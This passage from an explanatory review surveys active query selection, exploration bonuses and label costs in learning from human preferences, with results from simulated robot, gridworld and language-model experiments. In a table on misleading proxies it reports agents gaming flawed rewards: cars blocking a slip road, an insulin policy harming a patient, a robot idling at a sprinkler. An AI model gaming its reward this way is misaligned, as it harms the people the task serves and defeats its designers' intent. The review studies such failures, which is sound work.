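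Das and colleagues choose the prompt and both responses together, taking the combination with the most uncertain feature difference. They also proved that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error when there are far fewer labels than prompts. Their example has N prompts, each with a better answer a and a worse answer a′. Each answer is described by two features, and the true weights are α · (½, √3/2). The features of a minus those of a′ are (1, 0) on every prompt except one, and (−½, √3/2) on the remaining prompt. On every prompt, a is better by α/2.

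A learner that picks prompts at random will probably miss the odd one. If α is large, the rater will also pick a every time on the ordinary prompts. Among weights of length at most α, (α, 0) fits these answers best. These weights give the right answer on the ordinary prompts, but on the odd prompt they score a lower than a′ by α/2, so the learned policy picks a′.

Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1). With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the learner then fails in this way about 90% of the time and loses 9.2 points on the odd prompt. Choosing comparisons by uncertainty avoids this failure, because after one question about an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the most uncertain difference and the learner asks about it next. If the rater picks a both times, the best-fitting weights equal the true weights.

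However, the theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. A loss of 9.2 points on one of 10,000 prompts adds less than 0.001 to the average loss. The result matters a great deal if the odd prompt describes a medical emergency, but hardly at all if it is gibberish that no user would send. Querying the most uncertain prompt does not distinguish between these cases.

Das and colleagues proved that the worst-prompt shortfall of their method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), shrinks roughly as d√(κ/T), where κ measures the flatness of the logistic curve, as in Dueling RL. They report that Mehta and colleagues' bound grows with κ rather than √κ. With reward gaps of up to 10 points, κ is about 150 times √κ.

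Das and colleagues tested a simpler version that picks from a fixed pool of existing pairs. With a pool of 5,000 pairs of film-review completions, a reward model trained on 250 labeled pairs chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 labeled pairs chosen at random. In a second test, on dialogue, both methods used 2,000 labels, and a reward model scored the APO policy's responses above the random policy's 60% of the time. To highlight the value of careful selection, Das and colleagues gave the dialogue pool a larger share of close calls than the original data, so the advantage might be smaller on ordinary data.

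### Letting the learner answer for itself

A learner can skip a comparison if earlier feedback already predicts the answer well enough. The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, described in the first section, requests comparisons only while more than one action could still be best. Halving Δ, the smallest lead of the best action over any other, quadruples the number of comparisons but only doubles the regret. Even in the worst case, the regret is at most on the order of √(AT) for A actions and T rounds.

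The algorithm achieves this without being given Δ. At first, it picks both actions at random from those that could still be best, which provides the most information. Once its estimate of the accumulated regret reaches the order of √(AT), it begins to favour actions with high estimated rewards.

Under this rule, the learner keeps querying near ties, although choosing the wrong response in a near tie does almost no harm. A threshold on uncertainty, like the one in Wu and Sun's query rule, lets the learner stop earlier and accept a small loss.

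Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, proved that with a suitable threshold, skipping a question need not cost anything. In their algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), each round has four steps:

1. Draw a baseline response at random.
2. For every response, estimate its lead over the baseline and add a bonus for uncertainty about that lead. Take the response with the highest total.
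3. If the uncertainty about this pair is at most Γ, use the response without asking for a label.
4. Otherwise, draw a response from the current policy instead, and ask the rater to compare it with the baseline. Then make responses with high totals more likely.

With high probability, the total for each response is at least its true lead and exceeds it by at most 2β times the uncertainty, where β is the size of the bonus. The learner skips a question only when the uncertainty is at most Γ, so the chosen response, which has the highest total, can be worse than the best one by at most 2βΓ. APPO sets Γ so that 2βΓ is less than Δ, the smallest gap between the best response and any suboptimal one, so the chosen response must be the best.

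For rewards linear in d features, APPO's regret and number of questions are on the order of d²/Δ and d²/Δ², respectively. Neither grows with the number of rounds or the number of possible responses, A, whereas Sekhari and colleagues' bounds contain A² and A³. Ji and colleagues count only the loss from the first response, on the grounds that users will choose the better of the two. APPO also requires knowing Δ in advance. An overestimate makes Γ too large, and the learner stops asking questions before it has found the best response.

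For language models, Ji and colleagues built a simpler method called Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO). It collects a rater's label if the model's scores for two responses differ by less than Γ, and otherwise trains as if a rater had preferred the higher-scoring response. The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the paper's description and query counts fit this reading. With Γ = 1.5, ADPO skips the rater whenever the model gives one response more than about an 82% chance of being preferred.

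ADPO thus replaces APPO's measure of uncertainty with predicted closeness, and it loses the guarantee. In the four-option example, the stalled learner scores s1 to s4 at 1.5, 1, 2 and 6. Under ADPO's rule, it would query any pair from s1, s2 and s3, whose scores are within a point of each other, and skip every pair that includes s4. Only a comparison of s4 with s2 would end the stall. But the learner gives s4 a 99.3% chance of being better, so it skips the query and trains on its own wrong prediction. Under APPO's rule, it would query the pair, because no comparison has included s2.

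Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 62,000 labelled pairs, and measured the average score on six public benchmarks:

| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own answers | 43,000 | 58.50 |

ADPO matched DPO with about half of the labels, but DPO gained only 0.06 points from the second half of the data. All of ADPO's advantage came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO scored 45.5 there and DPO scored 41.9. ADPO did slightly worse than DPO on the other five benchmarks combined.

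Training on the model's own answers for the skipped pairs gave a higher average score than leaving those pairs out. But relying on these answers more heavily did harm. With Γ = 1, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, and its score on grade-school maths problems fell to 20.4, from 27.9 before any preference training.

Raters could check the learner's answers on a random sample of the pairs it skipped. ADPO skipped about 30,000 pairs, so a 2% sample would require 600 labels and estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. The sample would reveal frequent confident mistakes but would probably miss a single important one.

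### When does exploration pay for itself?

Suppose a learner could test an unfamiliar option with three labels that cost 20 each. There is a 10% chance that the option is better than the current favourite by 5 points per round, in the same units as the cost. The labels cost 60. Once the learner has them, it expects to gain 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points in each remaining round. If there are T rounds in total and each label takes one round, exploring pays when

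0.5 · (T − 3) > 60

which means that T must exceed 123. A system that will answer ten thousand similar requests should explore, and one that will answer fifty should not.

The calculation so far assumes that labels are the only expense. Let p be the chance that the option is better, g the gain per round if it is, k the number of labels and c their price. Suppose the learner also loses ℓ points in each exploring round, pays R to retrain, and waits D rounds before the new policy takes over. Exploring then pays when

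p · g · (T − k − D) > k · (c + ℓ) + R

With illustrative figures, these extra costs soon outweigh the price of the labels:

| Costs included | Exploring pays when T exceeds |
|---|---|
| Three labels at 20 each | 123 |
| Also a loss of 4 points in each exploring round | 147 |
| Also 100 for retraining | 347 |
| Also a delay of 50 rounds | 397 |

The loss during exploration, ℓ, applies only if real users receive the untested response. When paid raters compare responses before release, ℓ is zero, but retraining and delay still count.

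The estimate of p matters as much as the costs. If the true chance is 1% instead of 10%, the first threshold rises from 123 rounds to 1,203. An overconfident learner may estimate p at one in a million for an option that is in fact better, and so rule out testing it however long the deployment.

The price of a human label depends mainly on the rater's time and wage. Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically took four seconds to compare two short clips, which costs 2 cents at an assumed wage of $18 an hour. An expert who earns $120 an hour and needs ten minutes to check two technical answers costs $20. At 2 cents per label, the three labels in the example pay for themselves within one round. At $20, the price matters, and Mehta and colleagues expect the cost of expert feedback to be a particular problem in fields such as health, safety and science.

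A language model can label comparisons for much less than a human rater, which makes exploration look worthwhile much sooner. If each label costs 0.2 instead of 20, the threshold in the example falls from 123 rounds to 4.2. But an AI rater may be consistently wrong, and repeating a question does not average out a consistent mistake. If there is a 40% chance that the AI rater would reject the better option, the expected gain falls to 0.3 points per round, and the threshold rises only to 5 rounds. However, in 4% of cases the learner would reject an option that was better, and further answers from the same rater would reinforce the error.

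Labels are much harder to justify when the possible improvement is small. Three labels are enough in the example because a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model recognises a 5-point lead 99.3% of the time. If the new option were better by only 0.5 points, the rater would pick it 62% of the time, and by Hoeffding's bound the learner would need about 123 labels to rule out that the two options are equally good. Those labels would cost 2,460 for an expected gain of 0.05 points per round, so the learner would need about 49,000 rounds to recover the cost. In general, when the lead Δ is small, the number of labels needed to detect it is roughly proportional to 1/Δ² and the gain per round is proportional to Δ, so halving Δ means the learner needs about eight times as many rounds to recover the cost.

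The price also affects how many labels a learner should buy over its lifetime. Ji and colleagues contrast their separate counts of regret and questions with work by Tucker and colleagues (2023), who charge a bandit learner for every reward it observes and prove that its total loss need grow only as T^(2/3). A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose N labels cost cN and leave an average error of 1/√N in each of T rounds. The total cN + T/√N is smallest when

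N = (T / 2c)^(2/3)

For a million rounds, this gives about 6,300 labels at a price of 1 and about 850 at a price of 20. Making labels twenty times as expensive should therefore cut the number bought by a factor of only about seven.

In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a robot subtracts each question's cost from its expected information gain, asks the question with the highest result, and stops when every result is negative. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports a test of this rule with simulated users in four environments, including a driving task and a robot arm. Learning stopped when total information gain minus total cost was close to its highest possible value. The rule is designed to maximise that value, so the test does not show that the robots stopped at the right time to behave well.

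The designer also has to decide how much a bit of information is worth. At a price of 20, the question that gains 0.53 bits is worth asking only if a bit is worth more than about 38. No single value per bit can be right for all questions, because a bit of information about two terrible options does not improve the policy.

Valuing labels by the expected improvement in the policy instead of in bits would solve that problem, but a learner that values them one at a time can miss useful ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an untested option is one point better than the favourite and a 90% chance that it is one point worse. If the rater prefers it once, the chance that it is better rises only to 23%, so the learner keeps its favourite whatever the first answer is. A second win raises the chance to 45% and a third to 69%, so the learner would switch only after the third. A rule that buys a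 label only when that label alone could improve the policy enough to justify its price would never buy the first one. The learner has to evaluate all three labels together, as in the break-even calculation.

### Raters who waver

All of these calculations assume that a rater has stable preferences and can express them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined what happens when this is not true. They draw on a study where people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each participant answered 60 questions a day for ten days, and six of the questions were repeated every day. For some of the repeated questions, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the participant's own usual choice. Participants were less consistent on questions they found difficult, and many changed how much weight they gave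 each patient feature from day to day.

Keswani and colleagues simulated raters with various kinds of instability and compared three ways of choosing up to 50 pairs to ask about: at random, by predicted closeness, and by expected information gain. The simulated raters mostly scored each option by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features.

The type of noise mattered more than the amount. When noise affected only the final choice, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, information gain kept its advantage over random questions even when the noise was large. Predicted closeness lost most of its advantage, as expected, because it cannot distinguish a noisy answer from a missing one. But when the rater's weights varied from question to question, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level. This is probably because active methods favour pairs with large feature differences,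 which are usually large relative to the noise. When the weights vary, the noise grows with the feature differences.

Active selection also did badly when preferences changed partway through. With five features and a change after ten questions, information gain overtook random selection within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random selection for the rest of the run, and sometimes worse. Both methods had used their early questions to refine estimates of preferences the rater no longer held, and the old answers still influenced which questions came next.

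The third problem was that the reward model had the wrong form. Some simulated raters used simple if-then rules, and others used features that the learner could not see. The further the rater's reasoning was from a weighted sum of the visible features, the smaller the advantage of active selection. With rule-based raters and few features, active selection was no better than random selection. These simulations are small, and no person answered questions that the algorithms chose. They suggest caution about using active selection for subtle moral judgements, but are weaker evidence about tasks in which people agree and rarely change their minds.

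An algorithm can also choose questions that people struggle to answer. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, warn that when a robot's movements are complex, the search for an informative pair can settle on two trajectories that reveal little about what the person wants. In their method, the person first demonstrates the task by controlling the robot. Each question then asks the person to rank two new trajectories and the demonstration. If the person prefers one of the new trajectories, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. Every question therefore includes at least one sensible option, and each ranking gives the learner the order of three pairs.

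Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that difficult decisions can nevertheless reveal the most about a person's preferences. They studied people who act when the probability of some danger exceeds a personal threshold. For instance, nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly reliable negative test, so the decision reveals nothing about the person making it. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test, the decision depends on how the person weighs public health against individual freedom.

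Locating the threshold to within ε takes a number of decisions proportional to 1/(p_c · ε), where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If all probabilities are equally common, a precision of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If every case is clear, no number of decisions is enough.

This is consistent with the simulations of wavering raters. In Laidlaw and Russell's model, the person is uncertain about the facts but applies a fixed threshold, so even a close decision is reliable evidence, whereas people in the kidney study were inconsistent about how much the facts mattered.

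Laidlaw and Russell's learner only observes decisions. A learner that could choose the cases would halve the range of possible thresholds with each question and reach the same precision after seven questions instead of about 100. But halving depends on every answer being right. If each answer has a 15% chance of differing from the person's usual choice, all seven are right only 32% of the time, and after one wrong answer every later question is about the wrong half of the range. Asking each question five times and taking the majority would raise the chance of getting all seven right to 83% if the errors are independent, but it would require 35 labels instead of seven.

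## What have experiments on simulated control tasks found?

In most experiments on control tasks, the rater is a program. Researchers take a task that already has a reward function, hide that function from the learner, and use it to answer the learner's queries. They can then score the finished policy by the true reward, which is impossible when the preferences come from a person. The results depend on which behaviours the learner produces and which pairs of them it sends to the rater, two choices that are easy to confuse.

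### Early experiments, 2017 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues compared their rule of choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing pairs at random, using 700 labels per task for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. The results were mixed, and random pairs did better on some tasks. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation that tested several explanations for this, concluded that the benefit of active querying depends strongly on the environment and the task.

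Another test changed when the learner asked for labels. If all the labels came from the start of training, the learner did poorly because its behaviour soon moved beyond anything the rater had judged. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A learner that asks about random pairs throughout training at least keeps getting labels for its new behaviour.

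Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, changed what the learner does before its first question. A robot with an untrained policy moves at random and reaches few distinct positions, so its clips are hard to judge and give the rater little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore for 10,000 time steps before asking anything. During this phase, the reward for reaching a state s is

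log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest of the states that the robot has visited. The reward is high in unfamiliar states, whatever the task. PEBBLE also stores all of the robot's past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, so each label affects more of the training.

On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method performed worse than its own reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. Lee and colleagues found that adding the exploration phase to this older method improved its performance on two of the three tasks. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 labels. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 labels for a series of backflips, but the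 methods differ in several ways besides the exploration phase.

The rule for choosing pairs mattered less consistently. On the hardest of the three tasks, which involved a four-legged robot, PEBBLE learned better when pairs were chosen for ensemble disagreement or for a nearly even predicted preference than when they were chosen at random. On the two easier tasks, neither rule helped.

### Raters that make mistakes

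The simulated rater in those tests never made a mistake. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with six kinds of rater. One is perfect and another follows the Bradley-Terry model. A third gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a fourth skips pairs in which both clips are bad, and a fifth declares a tie when the clips are about equally good. The sixth is short-sighted and gives each time step 90% of the weight of the next, so the first step of a 50-step clip counts only 0.6% as much as the last.

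PEBBLE and the older method did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the two raters that could pick the worse clip. Skipped pairs and ties did not cause this problem, and on the four-legged robot they were more useful than a perfect rater's forced choices.

Lee and colleagues also compared rules for choosing pairs on the four-legged robot task. The rules based on disagreement and predicted closeness again did best. Choosing pairs that were as different from one another as possible did no better than random selection. The disagreement and closeness rules led to more ties than the others but produced better policies, so a tie can be informative if the learner didn't predict it.

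Predicted closeness may have worked here partly because the raters were simulated. It doesn't distinguish rater noise from missing information, but a perfect rater always gives the same answer to the same question, so a prediction of 50% nearly always means that the reward model lacks information.

A more recent comparison suggests that the benefit of choosing pairs is still small. *LEMUR* (2026), which introduces a method for learning from several raters with conflicting preferences, found only a modest gain over random pairs from choosing the most uncertain pairs in a pool ten times as large as needed. For a fixed number of labels, clip length mattered much more.

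Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the learner more information per label but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length. Long clips will therefore look better in a study that counts labels than in one that counts raters' hours.

### Adding disagreement to the reward

PEBBLE stops exploring once the questions begin. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept exploration going with a bonus called RUNE. They trained three reward models from different random starting points and rewarded the robot at each step with

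r_total = r_mean + β_t · r_std, where β_t = β₀(1 − ρ)^t

Here r_mean is the average of the three models' predictions and r_std is their standard deviation. The weight β₀ was 0.05, and ρ sets how fast the bonus fades. With ρ = 0.0001, for example, it halves about every 7,000 training steps. PEBBLE's exploration phase favours any unfamiliar state, while RUNE favours states whose reward is still uncertain given the labels.

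They tested RUNE on robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World. They added it to PEBBLE on six tasks and to PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on a seventh. The table gives the average success rate at the end of training over five runs, with a full budget of labels and with half of it:

| Task | Full budget | No bonus, full budget | No bonus, half budget | RUNE, half budget |
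|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 20,000 | 46% | 35% | 51% |

RUNE matched or beat PEBBLE, the same method without an exploration bonus, on every task while using half the labels. It also learned faster than PEBBLE did with any of three other bonuses, which reward unfamiliar states or surprising outcomes without using the reward models. Those bonuses helped PEBBLE too, so some of the benefit comes from exploration of any kind.

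The evidence for any single task is weak. On Door Close with 500 labels, the success rate without the bonus was 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which over five runs means four complete successes and one complete failure. RUNE succeeded in all five of its runs. If exactly one of these ten runs failed by chance, there would be a 50% probability that it was one of the five without the bonus. The consistency across tasks is more convincing, but Liang and colleagues tuned the settings of each exploration method and reported the best results, an advantage plain PEBBLE did not have.

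RUNE's bonus is also small. The predictions lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus for three models cannot exceed about 0.06 per step. It can affect the robot's choice between behaviours with similar predicted rewards, but it cannot make up for predictions that are 0.1 too low at every step of a behaviour.

### Four tasks with a misleading proxy

PEBBLE and RUNE learn a reward function from scratch. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR, their method for repairing a handwritten proxy with preference labels, on four tasks where maximising the proxy leads to bad behaviour:

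| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | Resulting behaviour | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Omits their political cost | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Cheap treatment that harms the patient | 1,521 |
| Merging self-driving cars onto a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Cars block the slip road so that traffic on the motorway stays fast | 361 |
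| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Rewards standing at the sprinkler | The robot stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

The reference policy for the first task imitates real government strategies, the one for the second imitates a few runs of a standard insulin controller, and the one for the third imitates a few runs of a model of human driving. A simulated rater compares two whole runs, or thirds of runs in the insulin task, and picks one with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives under the true reward.

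PBRR compares every run from the learned policy with every run from the reference policy, so the 6,241 labels in a pandemic round come from only 158 runs, 79 from each policy. If the rater were perfectly consistent, about 1,000 comparisons would be enough to rank those runs and predict the remaining labels. PBRR might therefore need far fewer labels than it used, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this.

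They compared PBRR with five other methods:

| Method | Starting point | What the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| PBRR | Proxy | The learned policy with the reference policy |
| Residual reward modelling | Proxy | The most uncertain pairs of runs from the learned policy |
| Residual reward modelling with a constraint | Proxy | The learned policy with the reference policy |
| Online RLHF | No reward function | The most uncertain pairs from a pool of runs by both policies |
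| Online RLHF with a constraint | No reward function | The learned policy with the reference policy |
| Constrained training on the proxy | Proxy, never changed | Nothing |

The constraint is a penalty that keeps the learned policy's behaviour close to the reference policy's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the type and strength of the penalty so that these methods would perform as well as possible.

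After two rounds of labels, PBRR's policy was clearly better than every alternative in three tasks and about as good as online RLHF's in traffic. Two rounds meant 722 labels in the gridworld and traffic tasks, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every other method in every task, and its policies were better than the reference policies it started with.

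PBRR was also much more stable in every task except insulin. Some other methods eventually matched its performance, but theirs rose and fell as labels came in. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would not know when to stop such a method, and might deploy the policy from a bad round.

### The loss and the comparisons

PBRR differs from residual reward modelling in both its loss function and which comparisons it uses as queries. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested these differences separately. PBRR performed worse and less stably in all four tasks when they gave it the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Residual reward modelling with PBRR's loss still needed more labels than PBRR in every task except traffic. Both differences contribute, and the second test is the best evidence that comparisons with a reference policy can be more useful than the most uncertain pairs from the learner's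 own runs.

The constrained version of residual reward modelling also did worse than PBRR in the same three tasks when given PBRR's loss, even though it already made the same kind of comparison. This is probably because the constraint keeps it close to a mediocre reference policy, which PBRR uses only for comparison.

Another test replaced half of PBRR's comparisons with pairs in which both runs came from the learned policy. This change lowered early performance in the gridworld and pandemic tasks and later performance in the insulin task, but in the pandemic task the mixed version eventually overtook the original. Comparisons with a fixed policy seem to be most useful early on, before the proxy's largest errors have been corrected.

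Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested PBRR with a proxy that underrates good behaviour, changing the gridworld's proxy to penalise visits to three of the nine tomatoes. This kind of error causes the stall in the four-option example, but in the gridworld PBRR still came close to the best possible performance, though it needed more labels. It probably avoided the stall because each gridworld run consists of many steps. A run that waters an underrated tomato by accident can win its comparison and so reveal the error, whereas in the four-option example s2 never appears in any comparison.

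### Why PBRR did well without its fallback

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran PBRR without its optional fallback, a search for the most uncertain pair of policies, and it still matched or beat the methods that choose pairs by uncertainty. They also compared PBRR with two versions of online RLHF, one with PEBBLE's exploration phase and one with RUNE's exploration bonus. In the early rounds, PBRR outperformed both versions in every task except traffic, where it matched the RUNE version after one batch of labels.

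Some researchers suspect that exploration bonuses work poorly when most unfamiliar states are bad and the learner cannot easily recover from them. In simulated insulin dosing, for example, most ways of giving insulin harm the patient. A learner that seeks out states with uncertain rewards will find many ways to do harm, and labels on those harmful treatments reveal little about good treatment. A robot arm that misses a drawer can try again, which may be why RUNE helped there. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment tested it by changing the share of bad states in a task.

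The comparison with the bonuses also does not isolate the effect of exploration, because PBRR started from a proxy reward function while the methods with bonuses had to learn the whole reward function. A mostly correct proxy may save more labels than any bonus. A fair test would add a bonus to a method that repairs the same proxy, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

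PBRR without its fallback is not a purely greedy learner either, since half the runs that the rater sees come from the reference policy. Because random reference policies worked about as well, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference policy's variety matters more than its skill. This is compatible with PEBBLE's assumption that random behaviour makes for poor questions. An untrained PEBBLE robot would produce only random runs to compare, while PBRR compares a random run with one from a policy that is already pursuing the proxy's goal. If the rater prefers the random run, that shows the proxy has a serious flaw.

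Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could not compute the fallback for these tasks, so no run compared PBRR with and without it. The results therefore don't show how much, if at all, the fallback would have improved PBRR's performance.

Several features of the tests limit what they imply for practice:

- Each result is an average over only three runs.
- The learner needs a proxy that is mostly right. In many RLHF projects, especially those with language models, nobody has written one.
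- In every task except the gridworld, the policy started each round as a copy of the reference policy, so a sensible reference policy helped with more than the comparisons.
- To choose the learning rates and network sizes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used runs from a policy trained on the true reward. This helped all the methods that learn from labels, but a real designer would have no such runs.
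- The rater was a program. At one minute per comparison, a round of the pandemic task would take a person 104 hours, and it is unclear how reliably anyone could judge 1,920 steps of insulin treatment at a glance.

### A good policy can hide a bad reward model

All these experiments evaluate a method mainly by the policy it produces. That policy can be good even if the reward model is not, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned a reward model and a policy together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward model had captured the task, the new policy should have done about as well as the original.

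In one test, a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to run forward. The learner always received 2,000 labels, but the amount of training between batches of questions varied, with totals from one million to eight million steps. More training improved the original policy, which learned while the reward model was still changing, but it worsened a new policy trained on the frozen reward model. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good runs, so the labels cover good running in detail but provide little information about how to learn it. A new policy starts out stumbling, and the frozen reward model was trained on few labels of that behavior.

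This is a problem for a learner that queries only the behaviour it estimates to be best, even if that estimate is correct. Comparisons among excellent runs can be enough to maintain a good policy, but the reward model may not learn from them what makes other behaviour bad.

Their second example was a gridworld with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward by staying in one of them. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the labels hardly covered the other room, and single reward models sometimes wrongly gave high scores to places in it. Some of the new policies went to those places and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the models erred in different places.

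New labels can correct an overestimate of a state's reward once the policy visits that state, but only while the learner is still querying. A frozen reward model should therefore give conservative reward estimates for states that its labels do not cover.

McKinney and colleagues studied only simple environments, and in another small gridworld extra training did not make the new policies worse, even though the reward models moved further from the true reward by a standard measure called EPIC distance. Liang and colleagues reported that RUNE's reward models were closer to the true reward by this measure, but that may not mean they would train better policies. Training new policies with the reward models would test this more directly, and Liang and colleagues did not report doing so.

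Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on PBRR's repaired rewards. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, these policies came close to the best possible performance. Training for longer than PBRR had done in each round improved the pandemic policy further but eventually made the insulin policy worse, evidently because the repaired insulin reward was still wrong about some behaviour that the shorter training runs never reached. The researchers advise training a new policy for only as many steps as PBRR used during the repair. A designer who wants to train for longer would need to collect new labels on the behaviour that the extra training produces.

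## How many labels does exploration save for language models?

Published results range from saving more than 90% of the labels to saving none. Asghari and colleagues trained a language model with exploration on fewer than 20,000 labels, and it matched one trained conventionally on 200,000. But in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that their models learned no more from actively chosen pairs than from random ones. The two groups used different rules for choosing pairs and compared their methods with different baselines, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

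### A tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding, maths and science, with one label per prompt, and kept another 1,000 prompts for the final test. The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each label, it scored two responses and picked one with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model. They used the same rater in the final test, where a model's *win rate* is the average probability that the rater prefers its response to the original model's.

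For each prompt, the exploring learner generates sixteen responses, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the main reward model, predicts the rater's choice for every pair. The learner requests a label for the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich vegetables was positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral". The first pair differs only in wording, so only a label on the second could teach the learner about which answer is right. The ensemble had not seen any labels yet, so its disagreement came from the networks' random starting values. Random networks score responses with different meanings differently because those responses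 have different internal features. At the start of training, the rule therefore mostly favours pairs of dissimilar responses.

After 20,000 labels, the exploring learner had a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match.

### Fresh responses or better pairs?

The exploring learner differs from offline RLHF mainly in that it updates its policy after every 64 labels and chooses which pairs to ask about. Asghari and colleagues also tested periodic and online RLHF, which update the policy but do not choose pairs.

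Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 labels before its first new policy generates any responses. Until then it is the same as offline RLHF, so it cannot help explain the result at 20,000 labels.

Online RLHF is a much better control because it differs from the exploring learner mainly in querying a random pair of its sixteen responses. The exploring learner also uses a slightly more complex network for its main reward estimate, but that network did not help the other methods. The difference between the two learners' results is therefore a fairly good measure of the value of choosing pairs.

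Updating online and choosing pairs both appear to matter. Online and periodic RLHF did much better than offline RLHF, and the exploring learner did best. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, interprets the curves the same way: the two simpler methods help but do not match the exploring learner. However, the tenfold figure is for both changes together. These savings multiply, so updating online could account for a factor of five and choosing pairs for a factor of two, or the other way round.

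Online RLHF differs from offline RLHF in more than when its labels are collected. Offline RLHF trains its policy on random pairs of responses, using the reward model's predictions. Online RLHF also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, which gives a clearer contrast, and on a second batch of prompts that needs no labels. Some of its advantage may therefore come from making more use of the reward model rather than from fresher labels. Offline RLHF also had some help, because Asghari and colleagues saved its policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of prompts.

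### The affirmative nudge

Online training of this kind often improves a model for a while and then ruins it. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by going back to an earlier version or by lowering the learning rate, but both left them with a worse model. Their solution was to add a small positive constant, ε, to the training signal, which they call an *affirmative nudge*. The policy update changes the log-probability of a response Y, compared with a rival Y′, in proportion to

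P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

where P is the reward model's prediction. The learner uses each pair in both orders. Suppose the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.3 for that response and −0.3 for its rival. With ε = 0.05, they are +0.35 and −0.25. If the reward model rates the two equally, both become slightly more likely.

The paper does not explain why this prevents collapse, but the formula suggests a reason. If the learner sampled from its full policy, adding a constant to every signal would make no difference on average, because a policy cannot make all its responses more likely at once. But the learner samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so the nudge raises their total probability and lowers that of the rest of the vocabulary. Without the nudge, pushing down losing responses could shift probability to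 unlikely tokens that the learner would never sample, so it could not correct the shift.

The KL penalty was not enough to prevent this. In these experiments, it pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent versions rather than the original model, so it slows the policy down without limiting how far it can eventually move. The lack of a limit also helps exploration, because responses that were rare at first can become common enough to compare.

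### A thousandfold saving, by extrapolation

Asghari and colleagues also project that their learner would need only a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion, a thousandfold saving. They did not train on anything like that many labels. The projection comes from fitting this curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

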